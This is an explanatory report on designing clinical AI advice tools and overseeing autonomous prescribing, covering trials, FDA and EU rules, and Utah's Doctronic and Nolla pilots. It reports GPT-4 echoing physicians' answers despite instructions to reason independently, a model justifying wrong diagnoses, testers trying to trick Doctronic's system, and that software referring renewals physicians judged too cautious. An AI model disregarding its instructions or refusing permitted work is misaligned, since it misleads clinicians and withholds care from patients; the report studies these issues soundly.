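| Final answers, AI first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% (median 89.5%) |

The AI-first workflow scored 3.0 points higher than the other workflow (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it can't show that the order is unimportant. The AI-first arm scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16). This was a secondary result, and its interval is probably too narrow because the simple test behind it treats each physician's cases as independent.

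No arm of the study worked entirely without AI. The 75% comes from physicians who expected AI advice and later revised the same answers, so the gain may be overstated, as in other before-and-after comparisons. After the advice, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues found a larger benefit than physicians got from ordinary GPT-4 in the 2024 trial, and they credit the collaborative design. That is plausible, since the model alone scored about the same in both trials. But the participants' experience and training may also have helped. Only 8% of them had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in 2024, and a facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case. Because both arms had access to the comparison table, the trial can't show how much the table contributed.

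The researchers planted no errors, so the trial also provides little evidence about which order protects physicians from bad advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 153 primary care physicians, who named skin conditions from photographs. An image-reading model supplied the suggestions, about a fifth of which were wrong. In those cases, physicians who saw the suggestion before answering did worse than those who answered first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* adds that physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

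Xu and colleagues still describe the physicians as resilient to wrong advice, but without AI the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could rarely replace a right answer. The 153 physicians saw roughly 380 wrong suggestions in total. If their unaided accuracy was the same on those images, they would have got only about 44 right without AI.

The best order therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose that showing its advice first raises clinicians' scores by 3 points when the advice is right, because they are more open to it, and lowers them by 15 points when it is wrong. Showing the advice first would then give a higher average score if fewer than one suggestion in six were wrong. These numbers are invented, because no trial with a language model has measured both effects. A clinic might still have clinicians give their own answer first,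 accepting a slightly lower average score to learn what they think without the tool.

### When the model sees the clinician's answer

Models can also anchor on clinicians. In the AI-second arm, GPT-4 received the physician's answers together with the case. The developers had instructed it to complete its own analysis before considering those answers. To test whether it did, Everett and colleagues checked whether items from 29 sets of physicians' first answers appeared in the model's "independent" analyses of the same cases.

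| | Model had not seen the physician's answers | Model had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| All of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list | 3% | 48% |
| All of the physician's next steps appeared | 24% | 52% |

The researchers planned this analysis after the trial. It covers only two of the six cases, and another language model judged whether two phrases meant the same thing. Still, a rise from 3% to 48% is hard to explain unless the physicians' answers influenced the model.

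If the model sees a clinician's diagnosis before giving its own, it may repeat hers, and she may take the reply for independent confirmation. If she was wrong, she is then more confident in her mistake. Developers can prevent this without relying on instructing the model. The software can send the model the case alone, save the reply, and then send the clinician's diagnosis in a second request that asks only for a comparison. Her view can still influence the model indirectly, because she chose which findings to write down.

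### Advice that appears by itself

Clinicians who have to ask for advice control when the tool interrupts them, but they may not ask when they are confidently wrong. Unprompted advice reaches those cases too, but it may interrupt clinicians so often that they stop reading it.

Officers at Penda Health opened the early version of the tool with a button, and even after eight months they used it in fewer than half of visits. The version that Agweyu and colleagues tested runs automatically. When an officer moves on from a field in the record (a "focus out" event), the software sends GPT-4o what she has entered, without details that identify the patient.

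Fixed instructions define when the model should show a green, yellow or red signal, give examples and tell it to follow Kenyan guidelines. The developers set the temperature to 0.1, which makes the model's replies more consistent. Officers can copy parts of a reply into their notes or ignore it.

A colour lets an officer decide in a second whether to read further. But a wrong green signal may do more harm than a wrong sentence, because green means she can stop looking. The trial compared the whole tool with no tool, so it can't show whether the trigger, the colours or the advice made the difference. No trial has randomised clinicians to receive the same model's advice either automatically or only when they press a button.

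Patients never see Penda's interface, although those in the trial knew from the consent process that an AI tool might assist their clinician. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why patients were equally satisfied in both arms. Hiding the screen probably also makes it easier for an officer to disagree with the tool, since she doesn't have to explain to a worried parent why she is ignoring a red warning. Columbia DBMI describes the opposite situation, in which a patient arrives convinced by a chatbot and the doctor must both work out the diagnosis and talk the patient out of the wrong one. The drawback of hiding the screen is that patients can't question advice that affects them.

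### How many options to show

Showing several options should leave more of the choice to the clinician. A trial described by Medical Economics (2025) provides some support for this. Physicians who saw two, three or four suitable alternatives were more likely to depart from the existing plan. In a scenario about refilling an opioid prescription, they were nearly twice as likely to switch when they saw several suitable anti-inflammatory painkillers. An often-cited 1995 study had suggested that extra options make physicians more likely to keep the default.

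Those options were all reasonable treatments, whereas a list of possible diagnoses usually contains at most one right answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that a list of diagnoses can make diagnosis worse. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The first gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each, and the third gave one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan, typing each answer in their own words.

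| Output | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (80% counting the whole list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column cover cases where the model's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. In one case, a woman had a melanoma that had started in her eye and spread. GPT-4's list of five diagnoses put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list may stop physicians from considering diagnoses that aren't on it, and that a longer list looks more complete.

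The figures for wrong advice are less reliable than they look. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the radiologists did not see the same errors across formats. Judging by the accuracy figures, the list was wrong about seven of the 20 cases, the single diagnosis about five and the step-by-step reasoning about four. Radiologists also counted as having "followed" the advice whenever their answer matched the model's. Some would have made the same mistake alone, but the researchers can't identify them because they didn't record the radiologists' answers before showing the advice.

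### Showing reasons

When a model gives reasons for its advice, a clinician can check them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one physician noticed that the model had described a patient as having a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C). The physician could catch this error only because the model had written out its reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find errors. Their results support an advantage over the list but not over the single diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, no better than the 25–31% with hardly any explanation.

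Step-by-step reasoning probably helped the radiologists partly because it gave them better advice. GPT-4 was right in one more of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a single diagnosis. Radiologists adopted about 90% of its right answers, so that case could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right. But the researchers found no clear benefit from it among cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. After they adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds, the advantage over the single diagnosis was 7.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9.

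Xu's experiment suggests the opposite. Physicians saw the image model's prediction alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or text written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone and that the text helped them least.

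This may be because GPT-4 wrote its reasoning while working towards a diagnosis in the radiology study, whereas in the skin study the image model had already chosen the diagnosis and GPT-4V had to justify it, even when it was wrong. A justification written for an answer already chosen is poor evidence that the answer is right. The participants also differed in expertise, since radiologists read scans for a living and the primary care physicians could rarely name the skin condition without help.

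Citations raise a similar problem. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who thought a source supported the answer accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. Radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, although they did much better with one of them, so clinicians' preferences aren't enough to decide which format to use. The law may also require a tool to show the basis for its advice, regardless of how this affects accuracy.

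### Showing confidence

A confidence signal should direct a clinician's limited time to the advice that most needs checking. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, after their first trial found that planted errors misled trained physicians. They randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to see recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 either alone or with a "nudge", a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. Each physician worked through six written cases, and the recommendations for three contained planted errors.

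The nudge had two parts. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation also came with a percentage and a coloured light. Three models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated the recommendation, and their average rating set the colour. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that level but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

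Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge showed them which recommendations to doubt, unlike a warning to be careful. The trial can't show whether the accuracy line or the lights raised the scores, because everyone in the nudge group saw both.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it could hide a loss on the three where the advice was right. If physicians with the nudge neither gained nor lost on those three, they gained about 15 points on the others. If they lost 5 points by doubting good advice, they gained about 20 where it was wrong. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. A tool in routine use should be wrong much less often, so a loss on correct advice would matter more there. The last column below assumes that 5% of recommendations are wrong.

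| Effect when the advice is right | Effect when the advice is wrong | Average effect in routine use |
|---|---|---|
| +3 points | +12.2 points | +3.5 points |
| 0 | +15.2 | +0.8 |
| −2 | +17.2 | −1.0 |
| −5 | +20.2 | −3.7 |

All four rows are consistent with the overall result, so a nudge that helped in the trial could make decisions slightly worse in a clinic. To rule that out, researchers need to report the two kinds of case separately.

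Some loss is plausible because the colour thresholds may have put a warning colour on much of the good advice. Green required a perfect rating. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, a sound recommendation with an average rating of 88% would get a red light.

Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than real ones. The researchers wrote mistakes into the text and had three strong models assess it. When a strong model makes its own mistake, similar models may make the same one and rate the answer highly. A clinic should test such lights on errors the tool makes itself before relying on them.

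Penda also uses coloured signals, but its red light means that something may be wrong with the clinician's plan, so she should read the advice. In the nudge trial, red meant that something might be wrong with the advice, so physicians should doubt it. A clinician who moved between the two systems could do the opposite of what the designers intended. A few words beside the light, such as "check your plan" or "this advice is uncertain", would prevent that.

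### Keeping the draft from the patient

When software talks directly to a patient, a physician who disagrees with it may have to correct what it has already told the patient. Google's guardrailed version of AMIE avoids this by withholding individual advice. It takes the patient's history by text chat, then sends a physician a summary, possible diagnoses, a draft plan and a draft message. None of this reaches the patient until the physician has reviewed it and, if necessary, edited it.

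*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports a randomised test in which actors played patients in 60 scenarios. The AI system AMIE, a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and a group of primary care physicians all took histories without being allowed to give individual advice. Supervising physicians then reviewed the cases. AMIE took better histories than either group and wrote better summaries and draft plans, and the final decisions after review were also better in its cases. Supervision took less time than physicians' full consultations had in an earlier study.

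The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they don't normally take a history without discussing what it might mean. According to the paper, the study probably underestimates them. The time saving is uncertain because it relies on a comparison with a different study.

The supervising physicians always received a draft, whoever had taken the history, so the results don't show how much they decided for themselves or what they would have concluded from the conversation alone. In this AI-first workflow, the reviewer has never met the patient. A clinic could show the physician the conversation, ask for a provisional diagnosis and only then reveal the draft. That would use up some of the time saved, and nobody has tested whether it would improve decisions.

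Google's later study with 98 clinic patients used live supervision instead. Live supervision lets the physician step in before a missed question leaves a gap in the history, but it saves her little time. The study did not compare the two kinds of supervision.

### Whether the tool can place an order

A tool can have one of four levels of access to prescriptions. It may only comment, or it may fill in an order for the clinician to sign, place an order that she can cancel, or place one that she reviews later. At the last two levels, the patient can get a drug even if the clinician does nothing.

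None of the trials described here randomised clinicians between these levels, so the case for keeping a tool at the first level rests on an argument about effort. A filled-in form makes agreeing with the tool easier than disagreeing. With a blank form, the clinician has to enter a drug and dose whether she agrees or not, so she has to think about the dose at least once.

A drawback of blank forms is that clinicians mistype doses, and a tool that filled in the correct dose would prevent some of those mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to let the clinician enter the order and then check it with ordinary rule-based dosing software. If audits found that typing errors did more harm than wrong suggestions, a clinic would have good reason to switch to filled-in forms.

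### A specification for an antibiotic adviser

The design below is for a clinic that wants a tool to help clinical officers decide whether a patient needs an antibiotic. It follows one reasonable reading of the evidence, and the example patient is the three-year-old with fever and a cough from the first section.

The officer examines the child and enters her findings. Before any advice appears, she records a first impression with two taps: "probably viral" and "no antibiotic". The software has already sent her findings to the model, without this impression. When she leaves the treatment field, a panel opens beside her notes.

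The panel shows that the child's breathing rate is missing from the record and that the advice depends on it. It then makes one recommendation, to withhold antibiotics if the child is breathing normally and to treat for pneumonia if the breathing is fast. Below this, it gives the findings behind the recommendation, those that would change it, and the relevant passage of the national guideline with its date. The panel shows no percentage or coloured light, because nobody has yet checked such a signal against this tool's mistakes.

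She counts 46 breaths a minute, which is fast for a child of this age, and decides to prescribe amoxicillin. The order form is blank, so she enters the drug, dose and duration herself. If she had decided against the antibiotic, she could have closed the panel without giving a reason. The log records her first impression, the advice, the new finding and the final order.

| Feature | What it should protect | Basis |
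|---|---|---|
| The tool can read the record and suggest, but not order or message the patient | The clinician's control over what happens | Judgement |
| The clinician records a first impression | Her independent view, and a record of what the advice changed | Trial evidence, mixed: Xu and colleagues found worse results with AI first when it was wrong, but Everett and colleagues found no clear overall difference |
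| The model sees the findings before her impression | An independent second opinion | A small analysis of trial data by Everett and colleagues; the fix itself is untested |
| Advice opens without a request | Patients whose clinician would not have asked | Judgement, supported by Penda's usage records; Agweyu and colleagues tested only the whole tool |
| One recommendation instead of a ranked list | Her willingness to consider other causes | One trial, by Spitzer and colleagues, in radiology |
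| Reasons appear with the advice | Her ability to check it | Trial evidence, conflicting: better results for radiologists, worse for primary care physicians |
| Source passages appear with the advice | Her ability to check it | Judgement; the observational results of Chanda and colleagues suggest both benefit and harm |
| No confidence signal until the clinic has tested one | Good advice that a false warning might discredit | Judgement; the nudge trial found an average benefit, but half of its advice was wrong |
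| The order form starts blank | An equal effort to agree or disagree | Judgement |
| Overrides carry no penalty and need no written reason | Her freedom to disagree | Judgement; the Penda trial had a similar rule but did not test it |
| A log keeps each step | The clinic's ability to find errors later | Judgement |

The log should store the model's version and instructions, the exact findings the model received, its full reply, the time at each step, and the order the clinician signed. Without the version, a clinic can't tell whether a run of bad advice came from an update. Reviewers should examine a random sample that includes cases where the clinician and the tool agreed, since both may have been wrong.

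Logs can also undermine the rule that officers may override the tool without penalty. If managers rank officers by how often they disagree with the tool, officers will learn to agree. The clinic could let only a safety team see individual records and give managers totals for the whole clinic. The team should still discuss a dangerous decision with the officer who made it, whether she followed the advice or rejected it.

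These features take time. If recording a first impression takes ten seconds, an officer who sees 40 patients a day spends almost seven minutes a day on it. The clinic could ask for a first impression only when a patient has symptoms for which clinicians often prescribe antibiotics, such as fever, cough or a sore throat. It should also watch for officers who tap the same two boxes for every child, because recording a first impression only helps if the officer has thought about it.

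## Where advice ends and autonomous prescribing begins

A system prescribes autonomously when it issues or renews a prescription before any clinician has reviewed it. A system that only provides a blank order form leaves the prescribing to the clinician, but other systems fill in the form. Utah has authorised several companies to test software that may later send prescriptions to the pharmacy unreviewed. The table shows the steps leading to autonomous prescribing for a woman who is about to run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

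| Step | What the software does | What a clinician does before she gets the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Shows her blood pressure readings and the guideline | Decides and writes the order |
| Ranked options | Lists renewing, changing the dose and switching drugs, best first | Chooses and writes the order |
| Single recommendation | Recommends renewing at the same dose | Agrees or disagrees, and writes the order |
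| Drafted order with prior review | Fills in the renewal | Checks and signs it |
| Issued order with retrospective review | Sends the renewal to the pharmacy | Nothing (a clinician checks every order later) |
| Issued order with sampled review | Sends the renewal to the pharmacy | Nothing (a clinician checks some orders later) |

Prescribing becomes autonomous when the software issues the order. When the software only advises, the patient gets no drug unless a clinician acts. A clinician who reviews the order afterwards can warn the patient or cancel the next supply, but can't undo the doses already taken. If clinicians review only a 10% sample, they never see the other 90% of prescriptions.

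These steps describe when a clinician reviews an order, but not how well. A physician who signs 200 drafts an hour provides prior review but has little effective authority. A physician's name on the prescription doesn't show which step produced it either. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a physician approves each AI-generated refill either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the system, so the named prescriber may never have seen the prescription.

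### The FDA's four criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The conditions are in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. Software has to meet all four:

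1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern of readings from a monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

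The FDA takes the third criterion to mean that software may support a clinician's judgement but not replace or direct it. A list of suitable treatments meets this criterion more easily than a single recommendation, which leaves the clinician nothing to choose between. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, although they may apply, for software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. The agency can change this policy, known as enforcement discretion, without a new law.

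A developer can plan for that condition if the tool covers one disease with one standard treatment. Planning is much harder for a general-purpose language model, because clinicians may ask about high blood pressure, for which several drugs are often equally suitable. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a list of five diagnoses helped less than one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, so a developer who lists several drugs for legal safety might make the tool less useful.

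To meet the fourth criterion, a tool has to show clinicians what patient information it used, what evidence supports the advice and what its limits are. Clinicians also need time to read this, so the FDA considers software for time-critical decisions unlikely to qualify, however clear its explanations are. The reasons a language model writes may also not be what produced its answer, but a clinician can still check them against the patient and the guideline.

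Here is how the criteria would probably apply to three tools. These classifications are interpretations, not FDA decisions.

| Criterion | Antibiotic adviser in the record | Sepsis alarm on a hospital ward | System that renews prescriptions by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Meets it: uses typed findings | Fails: analyses continuous heart and breathing readings | Probably meets it: a photo of a pill bottle is not a medical image |
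| 2. Medical information | Meets it | Doubtful, because of the continuous readings | Probably meets it |
| 3. Supports a professional | Enforcement discretion if only one option is appropriate | Fails if it directs staff to start treatment | Fails: no professional receives a recommendation |
| 4. Basis open to review | Meets it if the clinician has the reasons and the time | Fails: staff must act at once | Fails: no professional reviews the basis beforehand |
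| Likely result | Not regulated as a device in practice | Device | Outside the exclusion |

Even with prior review, the renewal system might not fall within the exclusion, because it also questions patients directly. The FDA applies its other digital health policies to device software meant for patients. But software outside the exclusion is a device only if it meets the general legal definition, and it is still unsettled whether the systems in Utah do.

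### Human oversight in the EU and in US states

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to give overseers the training, authority and support they need. Together, these duties come close to requiring that overseers have effective authority over decisions rather than just sign them off.

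Article 14 asks for oversight in proportion to the risk, though, and does not require a clinician to approve each prescription. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards might therefore sometimes be enough under this Act, although national prescribing laws may still forbid it. Medical software counts as high-risk if it is a device that an outside body must assess, which includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The high-risk duties were due to apply to these devices from 2 August 2027, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed them to 2 August 2028.

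State licensing laws, which predate AI, are the main barrier to autonomous prescribing in the US because they reserve prescribing to licensed people. A few states have added rules specifically about AI. Illinois has barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy since August 2025, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Texas lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review the records it creates. Oregon forbids a "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a guide from the law firm Quarles. The guide also raises the question of whether a pharmacy in another state could lawfully fill a prescription that AI renewed in Utah.

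### Doctronic's renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules for one company if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. In October 2025, it signed an agreement with the state's licensing division and Doctronic, a health technology company. The division agreed not to treat Doctronic's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026; all three parties signed it despite its title). The service went live in January 2026.

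A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the names and checks a national prescription network, Surescripts, for a more recent prescription. It then asks why she takes the drug, whether it works and whether she has side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

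The agreement set out three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians would review every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they would review every decision after it was made. They would then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The office later tightened the first phase, so that each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions of its own before moving to the second. This was an improvement, because 250 patients spread over the list's 191 drugs would have provided little more than one case per drug.

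How much it improves safety depends on how the office defines the groups. The agreement's drug list puts cetirizine, a hay fever tablet, in the same class as prednisone, a steroid, and hydroxychloroquine, which can damage the eyes after long use. If the groups follow those classes, 250 renewals, mostly for hay fever, could qualify the software to renew hydroxychloroquine.

### The medical board's call to stop

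On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need changing or the drug may have stopped working. They warned that without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

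The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. Their response answered the worry about immediate danger, but not the board's objection to the later phases, in which nobody would review renewals beforehand.

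Officials and the board have since formed a joint working group. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm.

The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, another law firm guide, reports that the agency declined to comment and called the pilot outside its purview. This does not mean the FDA has found the software safe or exempt. Utah can waive only its own rules, so federal law may still apply to the pilot even if nobody enforces it.

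### What the first results show

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In cases where its software and physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

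In May, Utah published five months of results from its pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription refills. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the referrals, and considered the remaining referrals too cautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small and notes that the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own, though the state has started an independent review.

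For every 100 requests, those percentages work out as follows:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 (wanted more information) |
| Software referred the case | 19.3 | 8.7 (thought it too cautious) |

Overall agreement was therefore about 85%, not 91%. Kappa is about 0.61, assuming physicians would have renewed every case they thought the software had referred too cautiously. In most disagreements, the software was more cautious than the physicians. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the office as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

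The state also reported that the first or a second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. But a second physician reviewed only cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. A fair check would also send a second physician a random sample of the renewals the first had approved, since the second might object to some.

The program was still in its first phase after seven months, so the published results measure the software's performance with prior review, not yet its autonomous prescribing. Accounts of the next phase differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases, whereas the signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients. The original term ended in October 2026, and continuing the program required a new decision by the office.

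### Nolla's first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its software to issue initial prescriptions for acne. Initial prescribing goes further than renewal because no clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan within 10 to 15 minutes. It may prescribe only certain topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or refer patients who are pregnant, have severe acne or meet other exclusion criteria.

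ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more, the software issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a referral or a side effect.

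ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. The state's description matches the company's on all three points, so theirs is probably correct. The difference matters to patients because a daily review could catch a bad prescription after one or two applications, while a weekly one might catch it after seven.

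To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The state also requires that the software never miss a "hard stop", such as pregnancy. A serious adverse event sends every case back to prior review.

The question of federal regulation is more pressing for this pilot than for Doctronic's, because software that analyses a face scan to treat a disease probably also fails the first FDA criterion. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA needed to review it before launch.

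### What an absence of serious errors can show

If a fraction *p* of prescriptions contain a serious error, the chance of finding none among *n* independent prescriptions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Researchers set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with seeing none. The answer is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, so statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Prescriptions with no serious error | Highest compatible error rate | Chance of seeing none if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
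|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |

Even with a perfect record in Nolla's first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 3% of prescriptions. A perfect record in the next 500 would lower that limit to 0.6%. The true rate of serious harm is probably far lower for mild acne creams, but we would expect that because of what doctors already know about the drugs, not because of the pilot. A 0.6% rate of serious errors would be alarming for apixaban, an anticlotting drug on Doctronic's list.

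These limits also hold only if somebody would notice each error. During prior review, physicians are supposed to stop bad prescriptions, so an absence of harmed patients is weak evidence that the software is safe on its own. Counting the prescriptions that would have been unsafe if nobody had stopped them is more informative. Harm may also take longer to appear than the stages last. Nolla's first two stages may take as little as four and eight weeks, and acne creams often need two or three months to work.

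Sampled review is weaker still at finding rare errors. If the software issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and two are dangerous, a random 10% sample has only about a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but it misses problems that patients don't connect with the drug. A monthly sample is worth keeping because it can detect a large fall in quality after a software update, but it offers individual patients little protection.

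### Why 96% agreement is not 96% accuracy

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. Clinicians can accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones, so agreement can differ from accuracy. If the software is right in 90 of 100 cases, and clinicians accept all 90 right recommendations but miss six of the ten errors, agreement is 96%. It would also be 96% if the software were right every time and clinicians wrongly rejected four of its recommendations.

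Physicians are more likely to overlook errors when they see the software's answer first, as they do when approving drafts. In the trial in Pakistan, planted errors misled even trained physicians. Having two physicians approve each prescription helps less than it seems to, because both read the same questionnaire and look at the same scan, so they will often miss the same errors. If each missed 60% of errors independently, both would miss 36%, and this overlap makes that share larger.

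High agreement is also easy to reach when nearly every case has the same answer. If physicians would approve 95% of renewal requests, a program that approved every request would match their decisions 95% of the time and catch none of the unsafe requests. Researchers should separately report how often the software approves requests that physicians would refuse.

The evidence in Doctronic's proposal has a similar weakness. The company compared its software with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The main diagnosis matched in 81% of cases, but the treatment plan "aligned" in 99.2%. Either many of the conflicting diagnoses called for the same treatment, or the test for alignment was lenient. Neither explanation would mean that the plans were right, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions for long-term drugs.

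Physicians don't always agree with each other, so their rate of agreement is a fairer standard for the software than 100%. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's software as often as with each other. But physicians who judge a case from the history the software collected can't see what it failed to ask. Abaluck and colleagues found a similar gap in Nigeria between readers of the notes and physicians who had examined the patients.

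Small samples also cannot test these thresholds reliably. If physicians agree with 95 of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 89% to 98%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set stricter thresholds for Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, requiring over 98% agreement to leave the first phase and over 99% to leave the second. A hundred cases are too few to reliably distinguish agreement rates of 95%, 98% and 99%.

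A better test would have physicians take their own history from a random sample of patients and decide before seeing the software's answer. An independent panel could then settle the disagreements. This would cost more than having physicians approve drafts, but it would measure how accurate the software is rather than how often physicians accept its answers.

### The case for autonomy

Supporters of autonomous prescribing point to patients who can't get a doctor's approval in time. Doctronic's *Utah Becomes the First State to Let AI Handle Prescription Refills* describes someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, waits three weeks for an appointment and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke. The company's proposal to the state adds that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The company argues that renewing a prescription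 requires little clinical judgement if the patient has taken the same pill for two years and nothing has changed.

Such patients exist, but the argument supports an online renewal service more than autonomy. Patients in Doctronic's first phase already got renewals without an appointment, and a physician still approved each one. Dropping prior review saves only the physician's time and the patient's wait. Physicians could also write prescriptions that last longer. Doctronic's own proposal cites an American Medical Association article claiming that annual refills can save physicians two hours a day.

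Cost is a stronger argument for dropping prior review. Dinsmore reports that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. If a proper check takes two minutes and a physician costs $120 an hour, which are invented but plausible figures, the check alone costs $4. A company would then have to raise the price, lose money or hurry its physicians. If hurried physicians catch almost no dangerous renewals, patients pay for prior review and get little protection, and careful review of a well-chosen sample might be a better use of the money. That has to be shown for each group of drugs by measuring how many dangerous renewals physicians stop.

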